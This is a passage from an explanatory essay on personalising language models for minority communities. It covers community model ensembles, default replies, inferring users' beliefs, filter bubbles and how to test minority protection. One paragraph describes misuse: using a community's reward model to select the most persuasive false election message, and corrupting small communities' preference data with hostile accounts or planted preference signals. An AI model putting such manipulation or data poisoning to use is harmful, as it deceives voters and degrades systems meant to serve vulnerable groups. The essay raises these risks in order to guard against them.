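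Fitting a model to one person can also weaken its other abilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues found that individual reward models became up to 20% worse on standard tests of safety and reasoning. The losses were large on the two datasets where users disagreed most and small on the third. So people with rare views may get a model that suits their tastes better but is worse at detecting dangerous or illogical answers.

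### Stating a viewpoint and consulting community models

A user can instead tell the model which viewpoint to take. This requires no comparisons, so it can help someone whose views are rare among annotators if the model learned enough about the viewpoint from its original training text. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a group's name alone is weak evidence of what its members think. A developer can give the model stronger evidence by adding examples of members' actual judgments to the prompt.

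*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes another approach, in which a large general model works with several smaller models, each trained on text that represents one community. *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark for pluralism in healthcare, sets out three ways to combine the models. The general model can summarise comments from all the community models, or it can select the most relevant comment and base its reply on that. It can also average the community models' answer probabilities, giving each community a chosen weight. In the running example, the summary would cover both a and c, selection would produce one or the other, and averaging would produce a in 70% of replies if the weights matched the communities' sizes.

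A community could build its own model and add it to the collection, which would give its members more control than they would have through a few weights in a company's reward model. The community models add little computation if they have seven billion parameters and the general one has hundreds of billions. Finding enough text that represents each community is harder. Small communities may have written little, and much of the text about them may come from outsiders. People who belong to several communities are also hard to represent, since each community's model could fail to reflect their views.

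The general model also chooses which community's model to use, so if it fails to identify a question as concerning the smaller community, it won't use that community's model. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) organises viewpoints by role instead. This may suit people whose needs change with the situation, but the system still has to identify the right role.

### Decisions that people still share

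Separate replies don't resolve a disagreement when one reply affects many people. Suppose the head of a school that serves both communities asks a model to draft rules on religious dress. A model fitted to the head's values will draft rules that suit the head, and everyone else will have to follow them. Personalisation therefore gives extra power to people who already have authority over others. If each of the hundred people were equally likely to be the head, this would amount to random dictatorship, and the smaller community's view would prevail 30% of the time. If only one head in twenty comes from that community, the figure is 5%.

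A developer could limit this by using personal values for private requests and a shared standard for anything that binds other people. In the school example, the shared standard might be b. But the model would have to tell the two kinds of request apart, and the head could hide the purpose of the draft. Many requests are also only partly private, such as a parent's question about how to raise a child.

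The default reply is another shared decision. The table shows how the choice of default would affect the average value to each group if only a fifth of each community told the model which viewpoint it wanted.

| Default reply | Average value to the seventy | Average value to the thirty |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 |
| b | 8.4 | 8.4 |

If a is the default, 80% of the thirty would have to ask for c before their average value reached 8. Choosing a better default therefore helps the minority more than offering a choice that few people use. Current defaults may serve minorities poorly, since *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that default replies from a range of models vary far less than people's preferences do.

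Someone also has to decide how far personalisation may go, and a rule that each viewpoint needs a minimum level of support could deny the thirty reply c. Setting this limit brings back the problem of combining preferences, but the question is easier to settle because the hundred people only need to agree on which replies others may have, not on which reply is best. Many of the seventy may not mind if the thirty receive c.

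A vote on those bounds is still risky for a minority, because the preferences it counts are almost all what Dworkin called external preferences, or preferences about what other people get. A developer could instead keep every viewpoint, however few people hold it, unless acting on it would harm somebody. Judgments about harm can be disputed too, but this rule at least puts the burden of proof on those who want to take c away.

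### Guessing what a person believes

A model that waits for people to state their views will often have to use the default, so a developer may want it to infer those views from names, locations or past chats. Such inference works worst for small groups. Suppose a model identifies a person's community correctly 90% of the time. In the running example, it would on average correctly place 27 of the 30 members of the smaller community and wrongly add 7 of the other 70 people. If the smaller community had only five of the 100 people, the model would on average place 4.5 of them correctly and add 9.5 outsiders, so about two thirds of the people it treated as members would belong to the other community.

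A model that correctly guesses that a user belongs to the smaller community can still stereotype them. They may have left its religion, disagree with its leaders or just want practical advice. The guess can also expose someone who shares a phone with relatives or lives under a hostile government. Asking users which viewpoint they want avoids most wrong guesses, and *CommunityBench* (2026), a benchmark for how well models align with communities, mentions earlier work that lets users choose a set of values. Users also need to be able to see and change what the model has assumed about them. For someone who can't safely reveal a belief, a neutral reply such as b may be the only useful protection.

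Even accurate personalisation can isolate a minority. If the seventy always receive a, they may never hear the case for c, and the thirty lose a chance to persuade them. Dong, Hu and colleagues warn that personalised models could create filter bubbles and increase polarisation, though their experiments did not measure either. A model could reduce this risk by adding a brief note to the advice people prefer, saying that others see the matter differently. It could also make the same factual claims to everyone.

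A model that predicts what a community likes can also help someone manipulate it. A propagandist could generate a hundred versions of a false message about an election and send the one that the community's reward model scores highest. Small communities' models are also easier to corrupt. If ten hostile accounts join the thirty people supplying a community's preferences, they make up a quarter of its contributors, but if they joined a combined pool of a hundred people, they would make up only 9%. Eldagla and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant false signs of individual preferences in a dataset, leading a developer to build a personalised system that serves its users badly. Checking who contributes would make such attacks harder, but it would require members of a vulnerable group to identify themselves.

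### What a test of minority protection would measure

Wu and Bodhwani's survey found nine studies that tested steerable models against the responses of particular subgroups and seven that tested them against those of countries or regions. The survey's counts don't reveal how many of the subgroups were large enough for reliable results. To measure how far steering moves a model's answers towards those of the group's members, Wu and Bodhwani suggest calculating

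$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_g, P_H^g)$$

where $P_H^g$ is the distribution of group $g$'s own answers, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without steering and $P_g$ is its distribution when someone asks for the group's view. $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. One option is total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to make the two match.

A model can score well on this measure and still stereotype the group. Suppose 70% of a community's members favour c, 20% favour b and 10% favour a. A model that always gives a has a distance of 0.9 from the community's answers. If steering makes the model always give c, the distance falls to 0.3, an improvement of 0.6. Yet the steered model never gives the answers that the other 30% prefer. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately whether a model has dropped less common answers. They also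 suggest including questions on which groups agree, to catch models that invent differences between groups, and rewording the request to see whether the results hold.

These checks show whether a model describes a group accurately, but protecting the group requires more than that. In a fuller test, members of each group would use the system for their own questions, first with its default settings and then after stating a viewpoint. They would rate the replies and try to correct any wrong assumptions. The developer would compare their ratings with those for a pooled model and report the worst-served groups separately. Members would also judge replies written for other people that affect the group, such as the school's dress rules, because measuring only the user's satisfaction would miss that kind of harm.

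Such a test needs more people than most studies recruit. Estimating the share of satisfied members to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 members of each group. A random sample of the public would need about 1,900 people to include that many from a 5% minority, so the developer would usually have to recruit from small groups directly.

Communities could also write the tests. Outsiders may not know which questions matter to a group or which answers would insult it. Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups for their own answers to the same contested questions, then recording which answers each group considers defensible. They would also record who proposed and approved each answer, and any disagreement within the group. This would make it harder for a community's leaders to present their own views as everyone's, particularly if the developer picks participants at random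 instead of letting the leaders choose them.
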